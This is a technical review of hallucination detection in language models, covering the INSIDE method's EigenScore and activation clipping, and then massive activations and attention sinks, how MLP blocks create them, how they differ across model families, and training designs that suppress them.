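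| Sampled answers | Eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|
| Detroit, Detroit, Detroit | 3, 0, 0 | −1.84 |
| Detroit, Detroit, Montreal | 2, 1, 0 | −0.90 |
| Detroit, Montreal, Toronto | 1, 1, 1 | 0.00 |

The eigenvalues add up to 3 in every row, but the average logarithm is highest when they are equal. When all the answers agree, two eigenvalues are zero, and each contributes $\log_{10} 0.001 = -3$ to the sum.

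The ten identical Detroit answers gave one eigenvalue of 5.235 and nine of 0.001, for an EigenScore of −2.63. The ten correct "electors" answers also scored −2.63. When the researchers asked where the body best absorbs iron, the samples ranged from "small intestine" to "fatty tissues" and scored −1.40. In these examples they treated a score above −1.74 as a sign of error, so EigenScore flagged the iron answer but not the Detroit answer, which was also wrong.

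Chen and colleagues justify the formula by noting that for normally distributed vectors, the log-determinant of the covariance matrix gives the differential entropy, a measure of spread, up to constants. That interpretation is only approximate here because the formula subtracts each vector's own channel average. Computing an ordinary covariance matrix would instead mean subtracting the average answer vector from every answer vector, so identical answers would have no spread. The formula's subtraction leaves one large eigenvalue even when all the answers agree, so the score depends partly on the size of the hidden states.

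### Clipping during generation

EigenScore cannot detect an error that never varies, so Chen and colleagues clip activations to make such errors vary. For each value $h$ in a token's hidden state at the penultimate layer, they apply

$$\mathrm{FC}(h) = \min\bigl(\max(h,\, h_{\min}),\, h_{\max}\bigr).$$

Clipping moves any value outside two thresholds to the nearer threshold and leaves other values unchanged. The thresholds come from a memory bank that stores the hidden states of 3,000 tokens and drops old entries as new ones arrive. For each channel, the method sets the thresholds to mark off the top and bottom 0.2% of values in the bank, or about six values at each end. It clips the current token's hidden state to these limits, and the rest of the network computes the next token's probabilities from the clipped vector. The model samples a token, and the process repeats until the answer is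 complete.

INSIDE gives each channel its own upper and lower limits, and clipping affects about 0.4% of values. ReAct put a single upper limit on all features and changed about 10% of them on familiar images. Because a channel that is large at every token gets wide limits under INSIDE, the method leaves outlier channels mostly intact. It clips values that are unusual for their channel, so it is closer to a test of input-dependent extremes.

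Clipping is applied at the penultimate layer, but EigenScore is computed from the middle layer, which comes earlier. Clipping therefore cannot directly change the EigenScore of a given text. It can only change the next-token probabilities and, through them, which answers the model writes. Any improvement in EigenScore must come from changes in the sampled answers.

### Detection with and without clipping

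Chen and colleagues tested clipping on LLaMA-7B and OPT-6.7B, two early open models from Meta. They used CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage given to the model, and Natural Questions (NQ), which the model had to answer from memory. They counted an answer as correct if a separate language model rated its similarity to the reference answer above 0.9. The table gives AUROC before and after clipping for three scores. Length-normalised entropy averages the negative log probability of the tokens over the sampled answers, and lexical similarity measures how much the answers' wording overlaps.

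| Model and data | Length-normalised entropy | Lexical similarity | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, CoQA | 0.687 → 0.700 | 0.748 → 0.766 | 0.793 → 0.804 |
| LLaMA-7B, NQ | 0.728 → 0.734 | 0.738 → 0.748 | 0.759 → 0.765 |
| OPT-6.7B, CoQA | 0.614 → 0.626 | 0.712 → 0.726 | 0.753 → 0.765 |
| OPT-6.7B, NQ | 0.740 → 0.748 | 0.715 → 0.724 | 0.771 → 0.779 |

Clipping improved every result, by 0.006 to 0.018 (0.011 on average). The paper gives no confidence intervals. With the 3,610 questions in NQ, an AUROC near 0.76 has a standard error of about 0.01. Comparing methods on the same questions reduces that uncertainty, but the three scores in each row are not independent, so the twelve results amount to four comparisons. The choice of grading rule had a larger effect than clipping. When the researchers graded CoQA answers by word overlap with the reference and raised the cut-off from 0.3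 to 0.7, the AUROC of EigenScore in LLaMA-7B rose from 0.764 to 0.835.

The paper's main comparison adds LLaMA-13B and two more datasets, SQuAD and TriviaQA. It applies clipping to EigenScore but not to the other scores, which slightly exaggerates EigenScore's advantage. For LLaMA-7B on CoQA, the reported lead over lexical similarity is 0.056, but falls to 0.038 when both use clipping. On TriviaQA, where most answers are a word or two long, average token probability does slightly better than EigenScore for LLaMA-7B, at 0.836 compared with 0.827.

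The energy score gained the most from capping in ResNet-50, but it was a poor detector of wrong answers in LLaMA-7B. Without clipping, its AUROC ranged from 0.451 to 0.668 across the four datasets. Chen and colleagues do not report the energy score's AUROC with clipping.

They did compare three ways of setting the thresholds. The results below are for EigenScore in LLaMA-7B.

| Source of the thresholds | CoQA | NQ |
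|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 0.793 | 0.759 |
| Current input only | 0.781 | 0.748 |
| Fixed in advance from a batch of inputs | 0.799 | 0.753 |
| Memory bank | 0.804 | 0.765 |

Three of the six results with clipping are worse than the result without it, so whether limiting large values helps depends on which values the thresholds select. The researchers attribute the differences to activation distributions that vary between inputs and datasets.

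All the INSIDE experiments kept the cut at 0.2%, a choice the paper bases on the three-sigma rule, which treats values more than three standard deviations from the mean as abnormal. The paper does not report clipping at other layers. Its layer comparison changed only the hidden state used to calculate EigenScore, and middle layers worked better than early or final ones. The lack of tests with other percentages and clipping layers is a considerable gap, because in ResNet-50, capping at the wrong percentile or depth had made detection worse than no cap.

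### Evidence on the cause of the confidence

INSIDE first supports its claim that extreme activations promote overconfidence with two plots from LLaMA-7B. One shows the activations of a randomly chosen token, and the other shows the values of a randomly chosen neuron over many tokens. The plots don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

An appendix counts the extreme values for four questions, all of which the researchers marked as answered wrongly. Two answers that the model repeated in every sample had average counts of 15 and 13, while two that varied had 2 and 3. This fits the proposal, but four chosen examples are little evidence. The paper also gives no counts for right answers, such as "electors", which the model repeated just as consistently as its wrong answer about the Stanley Cup. Without that comparison, the extreme values may accompany any confident answer, right or wrong.

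The higher counts may not be unusual. Chen and colleagues report that LLaMA-7B's hidden state has 4,096 channels. If the counts use the clipping thresholds, which mark 0.4% of the values in each channel as extreme, an average token would have about 16 extreme values. The repeated answers would then have a typical number, and the varied answers unusually few.

Another appendix shows what clipping did to the sampled answers for three questions.

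| Question | Before clipping | After clipping | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sang on "The Great Gig in the Sky"? | Freddie Mercury (10) | Freddie Mercury (9), Claire Torry (1) | −2.63 → −2.38 |
| What are the top five wine-producing states? | California (10) | California (5), Washington (2), New York (2), Michigan (1) | −2.42 → −1.32 |
| Who are you in *Assassin's Creed 4*? | Edward Kenway (10) | Edward Kenway (4), Connor (4), Alexander Hamilton (1), Ezio (1) | −2.67 → −1.68 |

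The first answer is clearly wrong, because the singer was Clare Torry. Clipping produced her name, misspelt, in one sample, but the score stayed below −1.74, so the method missed the error. The method flagged the other two answers, and Chen and colleagues count both as successes. However, the wine question asks for five states, and California is certainly one of them, though the reference answer was "Washington". In the third case, the reference answer was "third-person perspective", but the player does control Edward Kenway. Clipping made the model less sure of this correct answer, and because the label was faulty, the result was counted as a successful detection. The paper does not establish how often such labels affected the overall results.

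The examples show that changing a small fraction of the values can change the answers a lot. LLaMA-7B named Edward Kenway in all ten samples without clipping but in only four with it, which is unlikely to be chance. For this question, the extreme values that were clipped probably helped keep the answers consistent. But the paper has no control that changes ordinary values by the same amount.

The gains in AUROC do not show whether clipping made the model less overconfident, because the experiments did not measure calibration. INSIDE reports no expected calibration error and does not compare average confidence on wrong and right answers before and after clipping. It uses token probabilities only as detection scores.

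More varied sampling alone could raise AUROC. Suppose a model gives its right answers a probability of 0.99 and its wrong answers 0.95, and a detector flags a question if any of ten samples differs from the main answer. The detector flags 10% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.65. Raising the temperature by half lowers the two probabilities to 0.96 and 0.88, so the detector flags 37% of right answers and 73% of wrong ones, and AUROC rises to 0.68. The model was already less sure of its wrong answers, and the higher temperature made that difference easier to detect with ten samples. Clipping could raise AUROC in the same way, even if extreme values have no special link to errors.

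Chen and colleagues tested the detection scores at different temperatures and found that temperature had a strong effect. The consistency-based scores became much worse above a temperature of 1. The researchers did not compare clipping with a temperature chosen to make the answers equally varied, and they did not test clipping at random or adding noise.

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) come closest to such a control in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*. They tested Llama-2-7B-chat on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and added random values between 0 and 0.07 to the MLP activations in layers 20 to 32. Each sampled answer had its own noise, the same in all these layers so that it would not cancel out. They used the entropy of the final answers over ten samples as the detection score. At a fixed temperature of 0.5, the noise raised AUROC from 0.716 to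 0.761, while accuracy went from 23.64% to 24.09%.

This gain of 0.046 is larger than any from clipping, but the two are not directly comparable because the model, task and score are different. The noise did not target extreme values. Liu and colleagues also tested the noise at a temperature of zero, where it was the only source of variation, and the model's answers varied more on questions it got wrong. They conclude that wrong answers are less stable when something disturbs the network. That would explain why clipping helps detection even if extreme values do not make the model confident.

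### Later comparisons

Researchers have adopted EigenScore more readily than clipping. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) uses EigenScore as a baseline, taking the last token's hidden state from a middle layer as in the original, but explicitly leaves out feature clipping. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, describes a version that averages the last layer's hidden states over the answer's tokens, without clipping. These comparisons can test EigenScore but provide no evidence about extreme values.

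They also test somewhat different scores under the same name. *OpenHalDet* uses the last layer and the average over tokens by default, both of which Chen and colleagues had found inferior. EigenScore's advantage has not always been large. In one set of experiments in *Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models* (2026), its AUROC averaged 0.670 over four datasets, compared with 0.663 for lexical similarity.

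In *Generation Space Size*, Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025) used EigenScore to estimate how many different answers a model might give to a prompt. They wrote 9,300 pairs of prompts in which one allows more answers than the other, such as "Name a land animal" and "What is the fastest land animal?", and checked whether the broader prompt had the higher score. A version that averages over layers and tokens ordered 59% to 72% of pairs correctly in five models. The version they call the original ordered 49% to 57% correctly, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but it used the last layer instead of the middle one.

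The better versions therefore respond partly to how open-ended a question is. In the wine example, several different answers were reasonable, so the higher EigenScore after clipping did not indicate a mistake. A detector that treats variety as error will raise this kind of false alarm whether the variety comes from the question, the temperature or a clipped activation.

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a similar log-determinant without repeated sampling in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*. They measure how much a token's hidden state varies from layer to layer within a single answer and train a classifier on the result. Their main comparison includes neither EigenScore nor clipping, so it doesn't test the original claim about extreme values.

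## Massive activations: where they occur across layers and models

INSIDE clipped values that were unusual for their channel, at the tokens the model was generating. The largest activations in most language models occur elsewhere, typically at the start of the prompt, and hardly change from one question to the next. Sun and colleagues named these "massive activations" and studied them most closely in LLaMA2-7B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 channels.

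### Four huge values in LLaMA2-7B

In this model, massive activations occur only in channels 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token, whatever it is, and the first full stop or newline. A text has four massive activations, or two if it contains no full stop or newline. In one example, the four had magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. A short sentence has about 40,000 activations at each layer, so massive activations are extremely rare.

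The values appear suddenly in the output of layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30, and then fade. In LLaMA2-13B they appear in layer 4, in channels 2100 and 4743, and only at the first token. The chat versions of both models have massive activations of about the same size in the same places, so training for conversation did not create them.

Sun and colleagues suggest that models use the first token because it is the only one that every later token can attend to, and full stops because they carry little meaning that a huge number could overwrite.

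To test whether the values matter, the researchers changed them once, in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the computation run normally. Setting them to zero destroyed the 7B model's performance, while setting them to their averages did not. The same was true of the 13B model, whose accuracy on five benchmarks was 71.94% originally, 37.50% with zeros and 71.92% with averages. Guessing would give about 40%, so the model with zeroed values did no better than chance.

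The perplexity results are more relevant to confidence. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the 7B model's perplexity was 5.47 both before and after the researchers substituted the averages. On two other collections, it rose by 0.01 and 0.02. When they substituted zeros instead, perplexity was too large to compute.

### From massive activations to attention outputs

A massive activation stays at its own token, so it can influence an answer only if later tokens attend to that token. Each attention block first normalises its input. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest massive activations average 2,557 and −1,507, which alone bring the root mean square of a 4,096-channel vector to about 46. Before the learned scale, RMSNorm therefore turns them into 55 and −32, and shrinks a typical value of 0.2 to 0.004. The normalised vector then consists almost entirely of these two values, regardless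 of what the token originally meant.

Those two numbers are even more stable than the massive activations. Both massive activations vary by about 5.5% of their mean across texts, but RMSNorm keeps only the proportions between channels, so it cancels this variation if the two activations rise and fall together.

The attention block multiplies this vector by its key and value matrices, so the token's key and value vectors are also nearly the same for every text. From layer 3 onwards, the attention scores between ordinary tokens are mostly negative, while the scores for tokens with massive activations are slightly positive. After the softmax, these few tokens receive most of the attention. Tokens that receive a large share of attention whatever they mean are called attention sinks. In *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) traced the high scores in layer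 3 to the 58th and 122nd entries of the query and key vectors, which line up and make the vectors' dot product large.

The attention output at token $k$ is a weighted sum of value vectors, which Sun and colleagues split into two parts:

$$\text{output}_k = \sum_{i \in C} p_{k,i}\, v_i + \sum_{i \notin C} p_{k,i}\, v_i.$$

Here $C$ is the set of tokens with massive activations, $v_i$ is the value vector of token $i$, and $p_{k,i}$ is the attention from token $k$ to token $i$. The researchers plotted the sum over $C$ for several short prompts, in layers 3, 15 and 30. Within each layer, the sum was almost identical at every later token and for every prompt. They conclude that the model uses massive activations to add a constant to its attention outputs, much like the bias term in a linear layer.

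An and colleagues interpret the same mechanism differently. They note that sinks have unusually small value vectors, so the constant they add is also small. Yet the share of attention that sinks receive varies between about 20% and 95%, depending on the head and the token. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head that gives 95% to the sinks has only 5% left for the rest of the text. On this view, sinks mainly let a head reduce its output when the text requires little change. In support, An and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models and found that a built-in scaling factor prevented the extreme values, while a built-in constant did not.

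The two accounts imply different effects on confidence. A constant would push every answer in the same direction, while a scaling factor can change how much a particular question affects the answer.

### Extremes in the hidden state and inside the MLP

An and colleagues also mapped where extreme values occur within a layer. They ran LLaMA2-7B on 100 texts of 2,048 tokens and looked for values more than 1,000 times the average magnitude. In the layer outputs (the hidden states), these extremes last from the shallow layers through the middle ones and fade near the end. In the MLP activations, which are the inputs to the down-projection (the MLP's output matrix), they occur only in a few shallow and a few deep layers. In both places, the extremes are mostly at the first token or at tokens with little meaning, and in a few fixed positions in the vector.

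The two patterns differ because an MLP activation belongs to one layer, while the hidden state passes from layer to layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the MLP block of layer 2 produces the massive activations, which then pass through the following layers almost unchanged. Blocks in the last layers gradually cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. The output matrices with the most extreme weights are in layer 2 and the last two layers, which fits this explanation.

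Clipping a massive activation at layer 15 therefore removes a value that the model computed 13 layers earlier. Searching layer 15's MLP activations for the source would probably reveal nothing unusual.

### How an MLP block creates them

*House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) traced the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token through the early layers of Llama-3-8B. Many models expect this special marker at the start of a text. Extreme values first appeared in the MLP activations of layer 2, and the block's output matrix then passed them to the hidden state. Raman and colleagues found the same progression in LLaMA-3.2-3B.

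Oh and colleagues then tested the weights of the five neurons in this layer with the largest activations. In a gated MLP, the "gate" and "up" matrices produce two vectors that the block multiplies together, and each neuron has one row of weights in each matrix. The five neurons' rows contain 40,960 weights, about 0.0005% of the model. In one test the researchers set these rows to zero, and in another they kept them and zeroed every other row in the two matrices. The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks that Sun and colleagues used.

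| Model | Layer | Original | Five neurons' rows zeroed | Only those rows kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2 of 32 | 73.0% | 39.4% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 4 of 80 | 80.1% | 38.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 of 126 | 81.3% | 38.1% | 76.4% |

Removing five neurons reduced all three models to guessing, while removing thousands of others in the same layer did much less harm. The larger removal still raised Llama-3-8B's average perplexity on three text collections from 8.22 to 20.95. Oh and colleagues infer that pretraining concentrates on the weight rows for these five neurons, but the experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that the models depend far more on what these neurons add than on the rest of the block's output in that layer.

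Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace these neurons' strong response to the first token to one channel of the MLP block's input. They ran LLaMA-3.2-1B on sequences of five random tokens and examined the block in the second layer. In one example, channel 894 had a normalised value of 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.1 at the other four. Every other channel was below 2 in magnitude at the first token. The block turned the moderate value of 8.8 into outputs of around 400.

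To check whether channel 894 itself was responsible, they replaced the input with random numbers and moved the largest one into that channel. The output again contained massive activations, but it contained none when they moved the largest number into channel 0 or channel 1742 instead.

The explanation lies in the multiplication inside a gated MLP. Let $x$ be the value of the gating channel, and let $g_j$ and $u_j$ be the weights that connect it to neuron $j$ in the gate and up matrices. The activation of neuron $j$ is

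$$a_j = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_j x + b_j)\,(u_j x + c_j), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $b_j$ and $c_j$ collect the contributions of all other channels. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones to nearly zero. When $x$ is large and positive, the activation is therefore close to $g_j u_j x^2$ if $g_j$ is positive, and contributes almost nothing on that scale if $g_j$ is negative. Adding up the neurons gives the block's output,

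$$y(x) = x^2 \sum_{j:\, g_j > 0} g_j u_j\, w_j + o(x^2),$$

where $w_j$ is the column of the output matrix that belongs to neuron $j$, and $o(x^2)$ stands for terms that become negligible next to $x^2$ as $x$ grows.

If a neuron's two weights both equal 1 and other channels contribute nothing, an input of 1 gives an activation of 0.73 and an input of 8.8 gives 77. An input of −8.8 gives only 0.01, because SiLU suppresses it. In other models the weights are negative, so a large negative input produces the large activation.

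The output matrix concentrates the massive values in a few channels, whereas a quadratic response alone would make the whole output large. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, one neuron accounts for 99.98% of the squared coefficients in the sum, and its column of the output matrix has a few huge entries, as a massive activation does. Mao and colleagues found similar arrangements in five other models, each of which relies on two or three such columns. The table counts layers from one and channels from zero.

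| Model | Layer | Gating channel | Value that triggers the response | Main output columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | 894 | Positive | 1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 2 | 310 | Positive | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2 | 717 | Positive | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 1395 | Negative | 3 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 3 | 2 | Negative | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 5 | 4626 | Negative | 2 |

The gating channel is an input to the block, so it does not have to be one of the channels where massive activations appear. In LLaMA-2-7B, the gating channel is channel 310, while the massive activations are in channels 1415 and 2533.

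Mao and colleagues reject an earlier explanation, from *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), which assumes that SiLU leaves its inputs nearly unchanged at these tokens. They found that the cosine similarity between SiLU's inputs and outputs at the first token was 0.97 in LLaMA-2-7B but only 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The new derivation does not need this assumption, because it allows SiLU to suppress some neurons.

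The formula for large $x$ does not explain how the first token's $x$ becomes large. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced this partly to the RMSNorm step just before the MLP block. They call the layer where massive activations first appear the Massive Emergence Layer, which is layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. Before that layer, RMSNorm outputs are similar in size for the first token and the other tokens. In layer 7, the first token's output is much larger because the token's values are concentrated in channels with large learned scales. The MLP block then amplifies it far more. The quadratic formula would explain why a modest increase in the RMSNorm output matters so much, since doubling the gating channel multiplies the block's output by about four.

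Mao and colleagues also tested the link between the gating channel and attention sinks. They fed ten ordinary sentences to LLaMA-3.2-1B, overwrote channel 894 at the first token, and measured the average share of attention that this token received in the next layer. The share fell from 0.89 to about 0.46 when they set the channel to −7.5 or below, and at −25 the massive activations had disappeared. This is stronger evidence than finding massive activations and sinks at the same positions, because the researchers changed a single number and left the other tokens alone. In most sentences, the first token still got more attention than an even split would give it. With ten tokens, an even split would give it an average of 0.29, since early tokens have few others to attend to.

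In the same experiment, the sink kept its full strength at every setting above −2.5, including zero, where the $x^2$ term vanishes. This complicates the single-switch explanation. Other channels at the first token may be able to activate the neuron alone, or the sink may need less than the full massive activation. The researchers did not report how the intervention affected the model's predictions.

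### Differences between model families

Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the replacement tests on many more models and found that massive activations are not always necessary, as the LLaMA2 results had suggested they were. They included the BOS token in the results below because most models expect one, while Sun and colleagues had left it out of their main experiments. The last row of the table draws on a study of hybrids by Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*.

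| Models | Where massive activations occur | WikiText perplexity before and after zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | First token, and in LLaMA-2-7B the first full stop or newline; sudden onset in an early layer | LLaMA-2-7B: 5.13 → 8,977 |
| Mistral | BOS token at the start of the text; without one, the first delimiter | Mistral-7B: 4.99 → 26 million |
| Gemma 3 | First token, delimiters and, in the 4B and 12B models, some ordinary words; values grow from layer to layer | 4B: 6.88 → 172; 12B: 5.49 → 5.52 |
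| Models without gated MLPs | First token in GPT-2; also some ordinary words in Falcon-7B | OPT-6.7B: 10.99 → 10.99; Falcon-7B: 10.89 → 110 |
| Hybrids with linear attention | Just before each full-attention layer | Not measured; average accuracy fell by 22% to 64% of its original value |

Zeroing also changed perplexity by less than 1% in GPT-2 and Phi-2, two other models without gated MLPs. But the type of MLP does not reliably predict the outcome, since Phi-4 has gated MLPs and its perplexity rose only from 6.08 to 6.23. Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B, a recent open model. They also looked for a way to identify the models that zeroing harms, and found only a weak pattern. Zeroing tends to do the most harm in models where the values appear abruptly, stay level and vanish abruptly. Gemma-7B is an exception, because its values peak in the last layer and zeroing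 them still ruins the model.

Setting massive activations to their average values did little or no harm in almost every model, which extends the most important finding from LLaMA2. Where massive activations matter, the models appear to depend on their presence and approximate size, not on how they vary from text to text.

Owen and colleagues also dispute two of Sun and colleagues' generalisations about location. Sun and colleagues had described massive activations as roughly constant through the middle layers, but in Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma 3 models they increase with depth. These models normalise each block's output, as well as its input, before adding the output to the hidden state, and Owen and colleagues suspect that this causes the increase. Sun and colleagues had also tied massive activations to the first token, delimiters and words with little meaning, but in Falcon-7B and the larger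 Gemma 3 models they also occur at words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold". The two groups' training results also differ, since an attention design that removed massive activations from GPT-2 failed to do so in a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B have massive activations only when the input includes a BOS token. In one Mistral-7B example from Oh and colleagues, the first full stop had massive activations when the text had no BOS token. Adding one at the start moved the massive activations from the full stop to the BOS token. Two experiments on the same model can therefore get different results if they format the prompt differently.

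The results for Gemma 2 also depend heavily on the method of removal. Oh and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy in this family even when they zeroed the entire gate and up matrices in the layer they targeted, and they saw no attention sinks. Owen and colleagues zeroed the massive activations in the hidden state, which raised the perplexity of Gemma-2-2B from 8.05 to 102 but that of the larger Gemma-2-9B only from 6.38 to 7.09. Disabling the MLP block of one layer may not remove massive activations in a model that builds them up over several layers.

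Hybrid models, which alternate between full and linear attention, offer a different kind of evidence about why massive activations exist. Full attention, the ordinary kind, compares each token with every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation for long texts. Linear attention instead keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it at each token. Several recent models, including Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear, are hybrids. Su and colleagues studied hybrids built on five kinds of linear attention, in two sizes, with one full-attention layer in every 12. For the token that attracted the most attention, the largest activation within a run of linear layers came in the last layer before full attention in 99.4% to 100% of cases.

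The values fell between these spikes, but less so when full-attention layers were closer together. In a 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid based on Gated DeltaNet, a type of linear attention, values between spikes averaged 18% of the spike's height when one layer in 12 had full attention, 27% with one in six, and 78% with one in three. When every layer has full attention, the spikes merge into the long plateau seen in LLaMA2-7B. Su and colleagues found the same pattern in 12 published models with 1.2 billion to 397 billion parameters.

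In small hybrids trained from scratch with a single full-attention layer placed early, in the middle or late, the spike moved with that layer. This is good evidence that massive activations develop to serve full attention and are not tied to a particular depth. Deleting the four largest values before each full-attention layer reduced the models' average accuracy by 21.9% to 63.6%. Extending the spikes into the layers between the full-attention layers improved retrieval of information from real texts.

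### What a nearly constant value can do to confidence

Massive activations that hardly change with the question cannot be used to tell a confident error from a confident correct answer. The replacement tests strengthen this argument. Setting these activations to their averages makes them identical for every question, and in LLaMA2-7B this barely changed perplexity or accuracy, so the information that distinguishes one answer from another must lie mainly elsewhere.

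This is an inference, because the tests did not measure calibration, and small changes in opposite directions could cancel out in an average over many tokens. A direct test would again replace the activations with their averages, then compare how much confidence changes on right and wrong answers that started at the same confidence level.

The final normalisation treats each token separately, so a huge value at the first token cannot directly affect the answer through this step. In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activations have also largely faded by then.

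The input can matter even if the values of massive activations are fixed. In LLaMA2-7B, a prompt with a full stop has twice as many massive activations as one without any delimiter. In LLaMA2-70B, they can appear at digits, but only in some contexts, such as dates and years. A question's wording or format can therefore change the number of sinks. That might shift the model's confidence, but it has no obvious connection to whether the answer is right.

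Massive activations could more plausibly affect confidence through attention. A sink's key hardly changes between questions, but the query at the answer's token does, so the share of attention the sink receives depends on the question. Suppose answers A and B start out equally likely, the sink's value vector is zero, and one attention head would raise A's score relative to B's by 4 if it attended only to ordinary tokens. If the sink receives 90% of the head's attention, the head raises the difference by 0.4, and A's probability becomes 0.60, ignoring the final normalisation. If the sink receives 50%, the difference is 2 and the probability is 0.88. The massive activation that makes the sink possible is the same in both cases, and the change in confidence comes from the query. Some detectors of wrong answers use attention to sinks as a signal.

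Shi and colleagues argue that the constant key makes attention less able to adapt to the text. After layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the first token's hidden state points in nearly the same direction for every input. Their remedy, WeMask, modifies the first token's input to the attention block in the layers after massive activations emerge. It finds the channels with the largest learned scales in the normalisation step and sets a chosen fraction of them to zero.

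Masking 10% of the channels in an instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, with no further training, raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 64.43% to 64.91%. Accuracy was 64.63% with 70% of channels masked and 37.89% with all of them masked. The gains are small, and the reported variation comes from three repeated runs on the same questions, some with identical scores, so it does not reflect how much the results would change with other questions. The controls are more informative because they show that the benefit depended on which channels the researchers masked. Masking random channels, or the channels with the largest activations, substantially reduced performance.

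These experiments also did not measure confidence. Masking every channel gave a safety-trained version of Qwen3-4B its best score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, raising it from 66.2% to 79.8%. The same mask had cut the instruction-tuned version's accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, from 53.8% to 27.7%. In experiments that do measure confidence, a calibration score could similarly improve while the model loses most of its knowledge.

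## Models trained with other normalisation or attention designs

Deleting a massive activation from a finished model tests a network that learned to depend on it. A network trained from the start in a way that keeps activations small may learn to work without massive activations. If it predicts text just as well, massive activations are not necessary for good prediction. If they cause overconfidence, this network should assign lower confidence to its wrong answers.

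The main experiments are in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* by Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that named massive activations. Their baseline was a seven-billion-parameter Llama-style model trained on 100 billion tokens of web text. They also trained about 40 variants, usually changing one setting at a time, and measured perplexity, the largest activation and the "sink ratio", which is the share of attention heads that have a sink. A head has a sink if one token in the first half of a 64-token text gets more than 30% of the head's attention on average.

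### Sandwich normalisation and DynamicTanh

Llama models use pre-norm, which normalises the input to each block but not the output. Sandwich normalisation does both. If $h$ is the hidden state and $F$ the block, the two rules are

$$h + F(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad h + \mathrm{RMSNorm}\bigl(F(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h))\bigr).$$

Pre-norm doesn't limit how much a block can add to one channel, so a block could add 2,000. With sandwich normalisation, 4,096 channels and no learned scale, a block can add at most $\sqrt{4096} = 64$ to any channel. The researchers also trained a variant that normalises only the queries and keys on the input side, a technique from the OLMo 3 models.

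DynamicTanh replaces normalisation with a function that treats each channel separately. It computes $\tanh(\alpha x_i)$ with a learned $\alpha$, then applies a learned scale and shift. For example, RMSNorm turns the hidden state (2, 1, 1, 10) into (0.39, 0.19, 0.19, 1.94), and if the 10 becomes 1,000, the first three values shrink to 0.004 or less. With $\alpha = 0.5$, tanh gives (0.76, 0.46, 0.46, 1.00) in both cases, because a spike in one channel does not change the others. If DynamicTanh also replaces the final normalisation, a spike no longer shrinks the score differences that the other channels produce.

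| Design | Perplexity | Largest activation | Heads with a sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm (baseline) | 10.1 | 3,818 | 46.0% |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 520 | 44.7% |
| Sandwich, queries and keys only | 10.0 | 92 | 42.0% |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 153 | 61.0% |

The largest activation fell by between 86% and 98%, perplexity was no worse, and attention sinks remained common. The paper reports one value per design and no measure of variation between training runs, so the small differences in perplexity may be due to chance.

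"Without spikes" is also a slight exaggeration. Values of 520 and 153 exceed the threshold of 100 in the original definition of massive activations, although the paper does not report the medians that the rest of the definition requires. Sandwich normalisation does not rule out large values either. Gemma 3 models also normalise the output of each block, and their massive activations grow with depth. A learned scale above one raises the limit of 64, and several blocks can add to the same channel. Without a learned scale, reaching 520 would take at least nine blocks.

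### Why sinks can survive without spikes

To become a sink, a token needs a key that matches most queries better than other keys do. Under pre-norm, a spike achieves this by giving the token nearly the same key in every text. But the first token is already easy to distinguish. It can attend only to itself, so an attention block applies the same linear transformation to it whatever text follows.

Sun and colleagues found that the DynamicTanh model still used the first token as its sink, but they did not establish how. A few channels may become just large enough for the tanh function to output a value close to 1, which would give the token a stable pattern without extreme activations.

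Other experiments separated spikes from sinks more sharply. One used gated attention, which multiplies each head's output by a number computed from the current hidden state. A head can then reduce its contribution directly instead of giving most of its attention to a sink. Another counted training errors only from the 1,024th token onwards, so the model was never trained to predict from a short context.

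| Change to the baseline | Perplexity | Largest activation | Heads with a sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 3,818 | 46.0% |
| Ungated MLP with the GELU function | 10.1 | 3,369 | 69.3% |
| One gate per head, computed from the hidden state | 10.1 | 186 | 6.4% |
| One gate per head, the same for every input | 10.1 | 1,884 | 41.3% |
| Errors counted only from token 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 38,470 | 13.0% |

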